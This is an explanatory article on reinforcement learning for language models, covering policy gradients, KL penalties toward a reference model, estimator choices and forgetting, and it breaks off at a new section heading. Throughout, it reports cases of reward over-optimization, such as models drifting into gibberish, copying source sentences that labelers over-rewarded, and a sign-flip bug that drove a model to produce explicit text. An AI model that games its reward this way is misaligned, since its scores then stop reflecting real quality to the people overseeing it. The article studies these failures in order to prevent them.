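# Reinforcement learning on large language models: how it was made to work without losing general capabilities

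## How reinforcement learning changes a language model, and why early attempts gained little

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a system by scoring its actions and making high-scoring actions more likely. When RL is applied to a large language model, the model writes an answer to a prompt, a scorer gives the answer a number, and an optimizer adjusts the model's weights (the billions of numbers that determine its output) to make high-scoring answers more probable. Developers apply RL after training the model on a large amount of text, to make it follow instructions, steer it away from harmful answers, or improve its mathematics and programming. The technique became widely known through ChatGPT, the chatbot OpenAI released in 2022.

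All of a model's abilities depend on the same weights. An update that makes correct algebra more probable also changes weights that translation, factual recall and grammar depend on, and a reward for algebra does not measure those abilities. Early attempts at RL on text mostly had the opposite problem, because useful behaviour hardly changed. Later attempts, on stronger models, changed behaviour a lot, and the problem became how to preserve the abilities the model already had. Several techniques now make this workable, although researchers disagree about whether this success is due to the idea of RL, the engineering around it, or the models it started from.

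### Imitation first, then a score

A language model processes text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and, at each position, gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. In pretraining, developers train the model on a corpus that can reach trillions of tokens, raising the probability of the token that actually came next at each position. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) does the same on a much smaller set of example answers, often written by people. Both methods train the model to imitate text, with a correct token to copy at every position.

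RL has no correct token to copy. It treats the model as a policy, written π: a rule that gives each possible answer y to a prompt x a probability π(y | x), which is the product of the probabilities of the answer's tokens. A reward R(x, y) gives the finished answer a number, and the aim is to raise the average reward over the answers that the policy itself produces. Nobody can compute that average exactly, because there are far too many possible answers, but a few samples are enough to estimate which way to move the weights. The usual estimate, the policy gradient, goes back to an algorithm called REINFORCE that Ronald Williams published in 1992:

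∇J(θ) = E[ (R(x, y) − b) · ∇ log π(y | x) ]

Here θ stands for the weights, J for the average reward, and E for an average over sampled prompts and answers. ∇ log π(y | x) is the direction to move the weights to make answer y more probable. The factor in front of it, the reward minus a baseline b, sets how far to move and whether to move in that direction or the opposite one. The procedure therefore samples an answer, scores it, and raises or lowers its probability.

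The formula follows from the average reward for one prompt, which is the sum of π(y | x) · R(x, y) over all answers. The reward does not depend on the weights, so the gradient of that sum is the sum of R(x, y) · ∇π(y | x). Since ∇π equals π · ∇ log π, this gradient is the average of R(x, y) · ∇ log π(y | x) over answers drawn from π, and sampling can estimate it. The scorer need not be differentiable, so it can be a person, a program or a translation metric. Lambert (2025) explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that subtracting a baseline reduces the gradient's noise without changing its expected value, and that the noise is worst when rewards are sparse, with most samples scoring 0 or 1. The simplest baseline is the average of recent rewards.

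Suppose, as a toy example, that a prompt has only two possible answers, a right one with probability 0.2 and a wrong one with probability 0.8, and that a softmax function computes these probabilities from two adjustable numbers (logits). The right answer earns 1, the wrong one 0, and the baseline is the current average, 0.2. If the policy samples the right answer, R − b is 0.8. The gradient of its log probability is +0.8 for its own logit and −0.8 for the other, so with a step size of 1 (far too large for a real model) the logits move by +0.64 and −0.64, and the probability of the right answer rises from 0.20 to 0.47. If the policy samples the wrong answer, R − b is −0.2, each logit moves by only 0.04, and the probability of the right answer rises from 0.20 to 0.21. Both updates help, but most of the improvement comes from the occasional success.

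The reward can come from a trained model or from a program. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, and developers train a second network, the reward model, to predict which answer people prefer. Its output serves as the reward. *Back to Basics* (Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual order as SFT, then reward model training, then RL. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program grades the answer, for instance by matching a final number or running tests on submitted code. Both methods can use the same update rule, but their rewards fail in different ways. Because a reward model only approximates human preference, the policy can learn to produce answers that the model wrongly scores highly. A checking program is usually reliable about what it checks, but it doesn't measure any other quality of the answer.

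One more quantity comes up constantly, a measure of how far training has moved the policy. The standard choice is the KL divergence. For two distributions P and Q, KL(P ‖ Q) is the average of log(P/Q) over outcomes drawn from P. Take a frozen copy of the starting model, called the reference model and written π_ref, that gives two answers a probability of 0.5 each, and a trained policy π that gives them 0.9 and 0.1. Then, in natural logarithms,

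KL(π ‖ π_ref) = 0.9 · ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 · ln(0.1/0.5) ≈ 0.37

KL(π_ref ‖ π) = 0.5 · ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 · ln(0.5/0.1) ≈ 0.51

The order of the two distributions matters most when the policy gives the second answer zero probability. KL(π ‖ π_ref) is then only ln 2, about 0.69, while KL(π_ref ‖ π) is infinite. RLHF usually subtracts a multiple of KL(π ‖ π_ref) from the reward to keep the policy close to its starting point.

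### What "damage" means

People say loosely that RL has broken a model, and they can mean quite different things by it.

Forgetting is a decline in performance on tasks outside the new training. For example, a model trained on algebra can get worse at translation, even if its algebra is flawless. This happens because only the algebra is scored, but the training changes weights that translation also uses.

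Reward over-optimization happens on the trained task, and it can happen even when the model has forgotten nothing. The reward keeps rising while the quality it was meant to measure falls, because the policy has moved to outputs for which a higher reward no longer means higher quality.

Another failure is collapse, in which the policy repeats a phrase, copies chunks of the prompt, loses coherence, or gives nearly the same answer every time it is sampled. Ahmadian and colleagues call the KL penalty crucial because maximizing a reward model's score without it makes the output less coherent. Collapse and over-optimization often occur together, since the policy may endlessly repeat a phrase that the reward model overrates, but a remedy for either one does not necessarily reduce forgetting.

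When researchers write that a model kept its "general capabilities", they usually mean that it scored similarly on a fixed suite of benchmarks before and after training. A typical suite mixes multiple-choice questions from school and university subjects, arithmetic word problems, short programming tasks and reading comprehension. This is a reasonable way to detect forgetting, but only of abilities that the suite tests. If researchers look only at the average score, they can miss a drop on one test that is offset by a gain on another. A lower score also sometimes means only that the grading script can't parse the model's new answer format.

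Such a suite is much weaker at detecting collapse, because a test that accepts one letter out of four, or one final number, does not measure the variety or the prose of the answers. Ahmadian and colleagues trained several versions of the same seven-billion-parameter model, Llama-7B, on the same dialogue data with the same reward model. Answers from the version trained with PPO, a widely used policy-gradient algorithm, averaged 16.5 tokens, while those from the version trained with a variant of REINFORCE that draws four answers per prompt averaged 60.6. A multiple-choice test would probably miss this difference, which anyone chatting with the two models would notice.

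### 2015: the random start that never converged

In 2015, Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues at Facebook AI Research tried the policy gradient, by then over twenty years old, on text generation in *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks*. They saw two problems with training by imitation alone. The first, called exposure bias, is that the model always continues correct human text in training but continues its own output in use, so its mistakes accumulate. The second is that imitation does not optimize the metrics researchers used to judge the finished text, such as BLEU, which counts short word sequences shared with a reference translation, or ROUGE, a similar count for summaries. RL seemed likely to fix both problems because it trains on the model's own output and can use any metric as the reward.

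Early attempts were difficult because a text generator has so many choices. It picks among some 10,000 words or more at each of 10 to 30 steps, whereas an agent in an ordinary control problem picks among a handful of moves. Even a ten-word headline is one of about 10^40 possible strings, and a randomly initialized network has practically no chance of writing one that earns a useful score. Ranzato and colleagues report that REINFORCE from a random start never converged within a reasonable time on any of their tasks.

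They addressed this by starting with imitation. They put the perplexity of an untrained network at about 10,000, meaning it is roughly as uncertain as if it were choosing among 10,000 equally likely next words. A good language model trained on one of their datasets had a perplexity of 50. After the imitation phase, their method, MIXER, kept the imitation loss for most of each sentence and applied REINFORCE only to the last two or three words. It then moved the boundary back by another two or three words, trained again, and repeated this until REINFORCE covered the whole sentence.

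The method brought modest gains. ROUGE-2 rose from 13.01 to 16.22 on news summarization, and BLEU rose from 17.74 to 20.73 on German–English translation and from 27.8 to 29.16 on image captioning. It is less clear how much the reward itself contributed. Ranzato and colleagues also tested Data as Demonstrator, an older method that feeds a model some of its own output during training but uses no reward, and it already reached 20.12 BLEU in translation. But in summarization it did worse than plain imitation, so the reward seems to have mattered there.

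Their paper also contains an early example of over-optimization. The summarizer trained for ROUGE scored three points higher on ROUGE than the imitation model, but its BLEU score was lower, at 5.80 compared with 8.16, even though both metrics are supposed to measure the quality of the same headlines. Training directly on BLEU gave a BLEU score of 9.32.

### 2019: a reward that carried no information

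Over the next few years, machine translation groups widely adopted such methods and reported gains. In *On the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, Choshen, Fox and colleagues (2019) investigated what was producing these gains. In their central experiment, they took a pretrained translation system with a BLEU score of 30.31 and trained it with REINFORCE, using BLEU as the reward, which raised the score to 30.73. When they repeated the training with a reward of 1 for every output, good or bad, the score rose to 30.72.

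Even a constant reward can change the policy. Suppose both answers in the toy example above receive a reward of 1 and there is no baseline. Four times out of five, the policy samples the common answer, and the update raises that answer's probability from 0.80 to 0.86. One time in five, it samples the rare answer, and the update moves the logits four times as far in the opposite direction, so the changes to the logits cancel on average. But a translation system samples from any particular context (this source sentence, this half-finished translation) only a handful of times, and in most contexts it never samples the rare answer. Probability therefore accumulates on whatever was already likely. Choshen and colleagues named this the peakiness effect and measured it in the real system, where the average entropy of the next-token distribution, a measure of how spread out it is, fell from 3.45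 to 2.82. Earlier work had already found that merely sharpening a text generator's output can improve its scores.

They also simulated how long REINFORCE takes to make a better token the most probable one. The simulation used a vocabulary of 30,715 tokens and starting probabilities from a real translation model. The reward was 2 for one target token, 1 for the ten initially most likely tokens, and 0 for all others. The target became the most probable token within 100,000 steps only if it had started in second place. If it started below fourth place, its probability hardly rose even after a million steps. When the actual translation system did not already rank the reference token first, it ranked that token fourth or lower about half the time. They concluded that RL of this kind could help only where the pretrained model was already nearly right.

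Kiegeland and Kreutzer (2021), in *Revisiting the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, disputed part of this. They suspected that Choshen and colleagues had tested RL where there was little left to learn, because RL reused the data the system had already been trained to imitate. So they compared RL within the original domain with RL that adapted a system to a new one, TED talk subtitles. The table gives BLEU scores, which for Kiegeland and Kreutzer are those of the best single-sample policy-gradient variant.

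| Experiment | Before RL | RL with BLEU reward | RL with constant reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choshen and colleagues, same data | 30.31 | 30.73 | 30.72 |
| Kiegeland and Kreutzer, same domain | 34.12 | 34.51 | 34.13 |
| Kiegeland and Kreutzer, new domain | 20.35 | 24.86 | 20.35 |

In the new domain, the reward clearly has an effect. A related method that learns from five samples per sentence reached 27.08 BLEU. Details that Choshen and colleagues had treated as secondary also mattered. Subtracting an average-reward baseline, which lets the update make bad outputs less likely instead of reinforcing every output to some degree, added almost two BLEU points there. Still, supervised training on the reference translations reached 29.38, better than any of the RL variants. The case for RL in translation was therefore limited to situations where someone can score outputs but nobody has written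 references.

Kiegeland and Kreutzer refute the claim that the reward is irrelevant, but they agree with the other paper that the results depend on the starting model. They write that all their methods would fail if training started from scratch, because a random policy never samples a translation with a reward above zero.

### 2022: which tasks were ready for it

By 2022 general pretrained models had replaced purpose-built translators, so researchers could test RL on many language tasks at once. *Is Reinforcement Learning (Not) for Natural Language Processing* (Ramamurthy, Sifa and colleagues, 2022) compared supervised training, RL, and supervised training followed by RL on seven tasks. It used GPT-2 (117 million parameters) to continue film reviews in a positive tone, and T5-base (220 million) for the other six tasks, which included summarization, translation and dialogue.

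How well RL worked depended on what the model could do before any training on the task. For review continuation and summarization, where the model already scored reasonably well, RL tended to beat supervised training. On review continuation, labels were more useful for improving the reward than for supervised training, since RL with a learned reward outperformed a supervised model that had five times as much data. The untrained model was very poor at CommonGen, which requires a sentence that uses a given set of words, and at ToTTo, which requires a description of highlighted table cells. On both tasks, RL alone taught it to copy portions of the input. The KL penalty made this worse because it kept the policy close to a reference model whose own output on the task was close to nonsense. When RL instead started from a supervised model and used that model as the reference, it improved results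 on both tasks. Supervised training followed by RL gave the best results on nearly every task, with dialogue as the exception.

The review task also provides measurements of collapse. A sentiment classifier supplied the reward, and fluency was measured as the perplexity of the output under GPT-2, with lower values being better. Before training, the sentiment score was 0.489 and the perplexity 32.2. PPO with the KL penalty raised these to 0.602 and 33.8. Without the penalty, the sentiment score rose much further, to 0.838, but the perplexity also rose, to 41.9. Automated metrics did not always detect the problem. On two of the five tasks that people rated, they preferred the purely supervised model to the one with PPO added, even though the PPO model scored higher on the metrics. Ramamurthy and colleagues suspected that the policy had exploited the metrics in ways that only human readers noticed.

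### Why a good starting model changes the problem

One obstacle to reinforcement learning is that good answers can be rare. If a policy answers correctly with probability 0.2, eight samples contain at least one success 83 percent of the time. At a probability of one in ten thousand, that falls below 0.1 percent. When every sample fails, every reward equals the average, so R − b is zero and the policy does not change. The essay *bits per sample* suggests that RL may work best when the pass rate is well above one percent, and describes pretraining as a way of raising it. A pass-or-fail grade carries one bit of information if the policy passes half the time, but only about 0.08 bits if it passes one time in a hundred. Pretraining provides far more, about three bits per token for most of the run, according to Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier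 Models*. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) examines why RL works at all with so little information, and notes that a single grade may now follow hundreds of thousands of tokens. A plausible part of the answer is that choosing among behaviours a model already exhibits takes far less information than building them.

The policy also has far fewer likely choices at each step than the size of its vocabulary suggests. Ahmadian and colleagues found that after pretraining and SFT, the most likely token has about 60 percent of the probability, and the top 16 of 32,000 tokens have over 90 percent. This may be why explicitly reducing the action space helped little on the review task. When Ramamurthy and colleagues masked unlikely tokens during training, the sentiment score rose only from 0.602 to 0.611, though their gains on other tasks were more consistent.

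The short list also makes the gradient less noisy. Ahmadian and colleagues point out that the studies in which REINFORCE was too noisy to learn well had started from random or weak models. To test whether noise still mattered, they varied a PPO setting that reduces noise in the estimate of how good each token was but adds systematic error. Accepting some systematic error to reduce noise is usually worthwhile in older RL settings. On Llama-7B, however, reward was highest with no noise reduction and no systematic error, and it fell steadily as they reduced the noise further.

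The remaining problem is that a single reward covers hundreds of token choices. Suppose a policy writes two solutions to the same problem that are identical until the fourth line, where one goes wrong. The correct solution earns 1, the other earns 0, and the baseline is 0.5. The two updates to the shared opening are equal and opposite, so they cancel, and the net update falls on the tokens after the split. A reward for the whole answer therefore locates the error fairly well, but only because the policy is good enough to succeed on some attempts at the prompt while failing on others.

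Experiments partly support this. With the small GPT-2, Ramamurthy and colleagues got more natural text by discounting the final reward for earlier tokens; without the discount, perplexity rose from 33.8 to 41.0. Ahmadian and colleagues, using models of about seven billion parameters, treated the whole answer as a single action and saw no loss in performance. In comparisons judged by GPT-4, their simple REINFORCE beat the reference summaries 70.7 percent of the time, against 70.4 percent for a version that treats each token as a separate action. On dialogue with Llama-7B, the figures were 55.3 and 52.3 percent. The two studies used different tasks as well as different models, so the contrast is only suggestive.

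None of this removes the limit that Choshen and colleagues found. A concentrated policy mostly samples outputs that already have high probability, so an unlikely answer stays unlikely unless something forces exploration. Kiegeland and Kreutzer shifted the limit somewhat by sampling at a higher temperature, which flattens the distribution. This moved more of the reference tokens out of the lowest ranks. But every later sample still comes from the current policy. If an update erodes an ability that the next problem needs, the model solves that problem less often, and the reward has fewer successes to reinforce.

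## The penalty for drifting from the starting model

The most common safeguard against collapse and over-optimization is to charge the policy for moving away from the model it started as. Developers train the policy to maximize its average reward minus a multiple of its KL divergence from the frozen reference model:

J(π) = E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here r is the score from the reward model or checking program, and β sets the strength of the penalty for drift. Lambert reports that most RLHF implementations still used such a penalty as of 2026. The reference model is most often the instruction-tuned model, though it can be an earlier checkpoint of the RL run.

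Since this divergence is an average over the policy's own answers, training can subtract the penalty from the reward of each sampled answer:

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β · log[π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)]

The logarithm splits into a sum with one term per token:

log[π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] = Σ_t log[π(y_t | x, y_<t) / π_ref(y_t | x, y_<t)]

where y_<t stands for the tokens before position t. If the policy gives a token a probability of 0.6 and the reference gives it 0.3, choosing that token costs β · ln 2, or 0.69β. If the two probabilities are the other way round, choosing it earns a bonus of the same size. The costs push inflated tokens down and the bonuses pull neglected ones back up. Since the terms add up, the same β weighs more heavily on long answers than on short ones.

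The penalty is much larger for strange text than for lost variety. A policy is penalized heavily every time it writes something to which the reference model gives almost no probability, but the penalty for abandoning one of two equally likely answers is only 0.69β.

### What the policy converges to

The objective has an exact solution. For a single prompt, it is

J(π) = Σ π(y) · [r(y) − β · log(π(y)/π_ref(y))]

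Now define a new distribution by multiplying each reference probability by exp(r(y)/β) and dividing by the total, Z, so that the results sum to one:

π*(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z

Taking logarithms and rearranging gives r(y) = β · log(π*(y)/π_ref(y)) + β · log Z. When this replaces r(y) in the objective, the π_ref terms cancel and leave

J(π) = β · log Z − β · KL(π ‖ π*)

The first term does not depend on the policy, so only the KL divergence matters. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the best policy is π* itself. π* is the reference model with each answer's probability scaled up or down exponentially according to its reward.

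Suppose a prompt has three possible answers. The reference model gives A a probability of about 0.9, B 0.1, and C 0.000001. A is useless and gets a reward of 0, and B is good and gets 1. C is a broken string of characters, but the reward model wrongly gives it 2. The table shows the optimal policy at three values of β.

| | A | B | C | Measured reward | True reward | KL(π* ‖ π_ref) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
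| Reference | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.000001 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0 |
| β = 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.00003 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.4 |
| β = 0.1 | 0.0003 | 0.82 | 0.18 | 1.18 | 0.82 | 3.9 |
| β = 0.05 | almost 0 | 0.0002 | 0.9998 | 2.00 | 0.0002 | 13.8 |

As β falls, the measured reward keeps rising, but the true reward rises and then drops to almost zero. Lowering β from 0.1 to 0.05 turns a mostly good policy into one that writes only garbage.

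The ratio between two answers explains why the change is so abrupt:

π*(C)/π*(B) = [π_ref(C)/π_ref(B)] · exp[(r(C) − r(B))/β]

The reference model assigns C a probability 100,000 times lower than B's, but the reward model scores C one point higher. C becomes more likely than B once exp(1/β) exceeds 100,000, which happens when β drops below about 0.087. If C's faulty reward were 3 instead of 2, this would happen at about 0.17. If there were a thousand strings as improbable as C, each with a reward of 2, together they would become more likely than B at about 0.22. So the penalty protects the policy only while β is large enough relative to the reward model's errors, and developers rarely know the size of those errors in advance.

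This is the optimum, and a real run may stop well short of it. The starting model would produce C about once in a million samples, so C might never come up in training. That rarity isn't a reliable safeguard, though, because a real policy can also reach strange text gradually, through a series of outputs that are each only slightly unlikely under the previous version.

The protection depends on both the size of the error and the bad answer having a low probability under the reference model. If the reward model overrated an answer that was as likely as B under the reference model, the optimal policy would give that answer a higher probability than B at every β.

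### Melodies, molecules and conversation

The penalty was applied to music generation before text generation. Ranzato and colleagues had used imitation only as a starting point for RL. In *Sequence Tutor*, Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2016) argued that RL then overwrites what the model learned from data. To prevent this, they used a method from KL control, a branch of control theory in which an agent maximizes its reward while staying close to a prior policy.

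They trained a small recurrent network on melodies from 30,000 songs, froze one copy as the reference, and trained another with rewards for following rules of composition, such as staying in key, resolving leaps and not repeating a note too often. They divided the reward by a constant c, which is equivalent to setting β = c, and used c = 0.5 for their main results. The share of notes in excessively repeated runs fell from 63 percent to almost zero, and listeners preferred the new melodies to those of the original network. A network trained on the rules alone drifted so far that the reference gave its notes an average probability of about 0.026, the same as it would give random choices among the 38 possible actions at each step.

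Their paper also separates two effects of the penalty. Subtracting log(π/π_ref) is the same as adding log π_ref and subtracting log π. Adding log π_ref rewards tokens to which the reference model gives high probability. Subtracting log π rewards the policy for spreading probability across tokens, and without this term the best policy always picks the same token in the same context.

A second experiment, on generating drug-like molecules written as strings of characters, was less successful. The policy learned to score well by repeatedly producing the single character for nitrogen, or a long chain of carbons, and the researchers had to add hand-written penalties against both. Even then, the share of valid molecules rose only from 30.3 to 35.8 percent, and a standard measure of drug-likeness fell from 0.678 to 0.417, because the policy tended to produce simple, carbon-heavy molecules. The reward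 overrated these molecules, and the KL penalty did little to discourage them because carbon was already very likely under the reference model.

*Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog* (Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues, 2019) applied the same objective to chatbots. The bots learned from a fixed set of 14,232 exchanges between people and earlier bots. They were rewarded for asking questions and for signs that the person was enjoying the conversation, such as positive sentiment, long replies and laughter. Without the penalty, the bot asked a question every turn and filled every reply to the 30-token limit with phrases like "where did you say to me?". The penalized bot wrote plausible sentences and became more cheerful and polite. People rated each bot on five seven-point scales, and the penalized bots totaled 14.0 to 14.7, compared with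 10.6 to 11.9 for the others.

However, according to a footnote, the RL bots drew more of the rewarded reactions from people than the pretrained models did, but did not get better quality ratings. The penalty had prevented the damage that RL would otherwise have done, but the reward was too crude to make the bots much better than the pretrained models.

### OpenAI's version, and a bug

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, applied the penalty to a large pretrained model, the 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2, with a reward model trained on human comparisons. They used it to keep the output varied and to keep the policy within the range of text where the reward model is valid. They also relied on it to keep continuations coherent and relevant, because they asked labelers to judge only style.

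On the style tasks, labelers preferred the trained model to the original 88 percent of the time for positive sentiment and 86 percent of the time for vivid description. When Ziegler and colleagues removed the penalty in a test with an automatic sentiment reward, the model responded to a given prompt with the same gibberish every time, including "sound flowed instantly easily easily easily".

They noticed that runs with the same β but different random seeds could end at quite different distances from the reference, which made them hard to compare. For some experiments, they therefore chose a target distance and let a controller adjust β:

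e = (KL(π ‖ π_ref) − target) / target, limited to between −0.2 and 0.2

β ← β · (1 + 0.1 · e)

If the target is 10 nats (the unit of KL in natural logarithms) and the measured KL is 15, the error is 0.5. The limit reduces it to 0.2, and β rises by 2 percent. If the KL stays that high, β doubles in about 35 updates. The targets were 10 nats for sentiment and 6 for description, on continuations of about 24 tokens. These policies had moved a long way from the reference, since a KL of 10 nats means that a typical answer is about 22,000 times more likely under the policy than under the reference.

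By fixing the distance instead of β, the controller limits how much probability a reward error can shift, however large the error is. In the three-answer example, a policy within 1 nat of the reference can give the broken string C a probability of at most about 10 percent. Within 10 nats, the limit is about 76 percent, so someone still has to choose a safe distance.

Ziegler and colleagues also checked how close training came to the theoretical optimum, π*. For a smaller model with a known reward, they estimated the reward of π* by sampling many continuations from the reference model and reweighting them by exp(r/β). After two million training samples, the policy's reward was still well below the best achievable at its distance from the reference model, but longer training closed most of the gap.

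One night, a code change flipped the sign of the reward. This would usually have produced incoherent text, but the same bug also flipped the sign of the penalty, so training favored the lowest-rated text while the penalty still kept it to natural language. Labelers had instructions to rate sexually explicit continuations very low, so the model soon wrote only those, even for innocent prompts. The researchers were asleep and discovered the problem after the run had finished. The penalty had worked as designed, since it preserves fluency whether or not the reward is a good one.

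The summarization results show a less obvious failure. Policies trained with 60,000 human labels copied whole sentences from the source 71 percent of the time for Reddit posts and 98 percent for news articles. Labelers still preferred these summaries to human-written ones, 96 percent of the time for Reddit posts and 84 percent for news articles. Ziegler and colleagues suspected that some labelers checked for copying as a quick way to confirm accuracy. The original model already copied some of the time, so the penalty for copying was small, as it had been for carbon chains.

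### The objective as Bayesian inference

The formula for π* has the same form as Bayes' rule, which multiplies a prior probability by the strength of the evidence and then normalizes. Korbak and colleagues (2022) proposed interpreting the whole objective this way in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*. The reference model is the prior, exp(r/β) is the strength of the evidence, and π* is the posterior, which is the reference model updated using the reward. Since J(π) differs from −β · KL(π ‖ π*) only by a constant, training amounts to variational inference, a standard way to approximate a posterior by minimizing a KL divergence to it.

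In the three-answer example, B's extra point of reward is the evidence. At β = 0.5, it multiplies the odds on B by e², about 7.4, which takes them from prior odds of 9 to 1 against to posterior odds of about 1.2 to 1 against. At β = 0.1, the same point multiplies the odds by about 22,000. A smaller β therefore means trusting the reward more. As β approaches zero, the posterior probability of the highest-scoring answer approaches 1, as if the reward model could not be wrong.

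*Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024) presents this as an explanation of where the penalty comes from. It also distinguishes two divergences that are easy to confuse. The penalty measures the distance to the original model, which training is supposed to increase somewhat, while training minimizes the divergence to π*.

On this view, training without a penalty gives the policy no sensible target distribution, and the policy loses variety because of the objective itself. However, *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) points out that the equivalence describes what training converges to and only suggests what happens in practice. The gap that Ziegler and colleagues measured after two million samples is another reason for caution about applying the equivalence in practice.

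The posterior also never evens out the probabilities of equally good answers. If A and B both earned a reward of 1, the ratio of their probabilities would stay at 9 to 1 for every β. *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) cites a related result by GX-Chen and colleagues (2026), who found that how many kinds of answer the model still gives after training depends mainly on β and on the scale of the rewards relative to the reference probabilities. It depends less on the direction of the KL divergence, which textbooks usually emphasize.

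### True quality at a given distance

The penalty is supposed to help because distance from the reference model is a proxy for the risk of over-optimization. In *Learning to summarize with human feedback* (2020), Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI tested this by plotting summary quality against KL divergence from the starting model. As KL increased, people's preference for the summaries first rose, then fell, as true reward does in the three-answer table.

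Gao, Schulman and Hilton studied the pattern more systematically in *Scaling laws for reward model overoptimization* (2022). A fixed "gold" reward model stood in for the human judges, and they trained the policy against a proxy reward model fitted to the gold model's labels. This let them measure true reward as easily as proxy reward. They also compared training with a KL penalty to training without one and stopping early at the same KL. According to *Conditioning Predictive Models*, the penalty yielded more proxy reward at the same KL but no more true reward.

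The first half of that result follows from the mathematics. Among all policies at the same distance from the reference, π* has the highest measured reward, because any policy with a higher one would also have a higher J. The second half is an empirical finding, since the derivation involves only the measured reward. It suggests that the extra points came from the reward model's errors.

The comparison is evidence against the idea that a penalized policy is better than an unpenalized one at the same distance from the starting model, but it doesn't show that drift needs no control. Early stopping at a KL threshold also limits drift, and PPO, the algorithm used in these experiments, restrains each update. The finding is consistent with the review experiment of Ramamurthy and colleagues, in which fluency fell when they removed the penalty, because a run without a penalty presumably also ended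 further from its reference. The penalty's practical advantage is that a run can continue without someone having to pick the right moment to stop.

### Estimating the penalty from samples

Programs have to estimate KL(π ‖ π_ref) from samples, as they do with the average reward. As Lambert describes, they sample an answer from the policy, run both the policy and the reference model on it, and compare the probabilities the two models give each token. This requires keeping the reference model in memory as well as the policy.

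Two estimators are common. With w = π_ref(y)/π(y), they are

K1 = −log w

K3 = w − 1 − log w

The average of K1 over the policy's samples is the KL divergence by definition. K3 has the same average because w, which is π_ref/π, averages to 1. Weighting w by π and summing adds up the reference's probabilities, which total 1. Developers often prefer K3 because it is never negative and usually varies less from sample to sample.

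In the earlier example, the policy gives two answers probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the reference gives them 0.5 each, and the KL is 0.37. K1 is 0.59 for the first answer and −1.61 for the second, while K3 is 0.14 and 2.39. Weighted by the policy's probabilities, K1 and K3 both average 0.37.

However, a correct estimate of the penalty can still give a wrong gradient, and the weights are updated using the gradient. Changing the policy affects the average estimate both by changing the estimate for each answer and by changing how often the policy samples that answer. Programs usually account for only one of these effects. If they put the estimate in the reward, they treat it as a fixed number and adjust only how often answers occur. Programs that instead put it in the loss, which the optimizer directly reduces, differentiate the estimate but ignore the change in sampling.

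Tang and Munos (2025) and Zhang and colleagues (2025) identified errors of this kind mathematically. Shah and colleagues tested their consequences by training Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on competition mathematics with each estimator in each position. The table's third column gives the penalty's gradient for the first answer's logit in the two-answer example, where the correct value is +0.20. The optimizer moves against the gradient, so a positive value correctly lowers the inflated answer's logit.

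| Estimator and position | What the gradient reduces, on average | Two-answer example | Training, in Shah and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| K1 in the reward | KL(π ‖ π_ref), as intended | +0.20 | Stable |
| K1 in the loss | Nothing | 0 | Unstable at several values of β |
| K3 in the loss | Roughly KL(π_ref ‖ π), token by token | +0.40 | Stable |
| K3 in the reward | KL(π ‖ π_ref) minus KL(π_ref ‖ π) | −0.20 | Partial or complete collapse |

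K3 in the reward pushes the example policy in the wrong direction. The second answer has become too rare, and K1 gives it a bonus of 1.61, which makes it more likely. K3 instead penalizes it by 2.39, far more than it penalizes the common answer, so the rare answer becomes rarer. With K1 in the loss, the penalty's gradient averages to zero, so it should act like no penalty at all. Shah and colleagues suggest that it still adds noise, and that this noise destabilized some of their runs.

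K3 in the loss matters most in practice because GRPO, a popular algorithm that compares several answers to the same prompt, uses it. This penalty restrains drift, but by a different measure from the one in the stated objective. At β = 0.05, K1 in the reward did better than K3 in the loss on both models. For Qwen, the average relative improvement was 6 percent on mathematics and 19 percent on college physics, chemistry and biology questions, which were outside the training data. For Llama, it was 16 percent on mathematics and 4 percent on the science questions.

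It is unclear why the results differ. Shah and colleagues measured the entropy of the policies and their distance from the reference, and concluded that neither directly explained the difference. One possible factor is that the same β can produce penalties of different strengths. In the two-answer example, the penalty is twice as strong with K3 in the loss as with K1 in the reward, and in their experiments a larger β generally lowered performance. But they also tried K3 in both the reward and the loss, which restores the correct gradient, and this also outperformed K3 in the loss alone.

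Their results also leave it unclear whether such training needs the penalty. In another experiment, on predicting the inputs and outputs of code, the run with no penalty did best. The penalty was more useful in asynchronous training, where the answers come from a copy of the policy that is several updates old. There, K1 in the reward and K3 in the loss both stabilized runs that were unstable without a penalty.

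### Prompts that the penalty never sees

Even a perfectly estimated penalty covers only part of what the model can do. The objective averages over the training prompts, so the formula for π* specifies the best distribution of answers only for those prompts. Two policies that behave identically on them get the same value of J, even if one can still translate French and the other can't.

In the experiments by Ziegler and colleagues, the prompts were excerpts from novels, Reddit posts or news articles, depending on the task. On a summarization run, the penalty measured how far the model's summaries had moved from the original model's, but not whether its arithmetic or factual recall had changed. A low average can also hide a large change on a few prompts. For example, the average is 1 nat if the change is 100 nats on one prompt in a hundred and zero on the rest.

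Keeping the policy close to the starting model on the training prompts probably helps preserve its abilities on other tasks, since smaller changes in behaviour tend to go with smaller changes to the weights. Some later experiments also found that models that drifted further on the new task tended to forget more of the old ones. But the penalty is not always enough. OpenAI trained InstructGPT, its 2022 instruction-following model, with a KL penalty, and the model's scores on public language benchmarks still fell. OpenAI addressed this by mixing pretraining text back into the training.

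## Benchmark losses after human-feedback training, and the use of old data to prevent them

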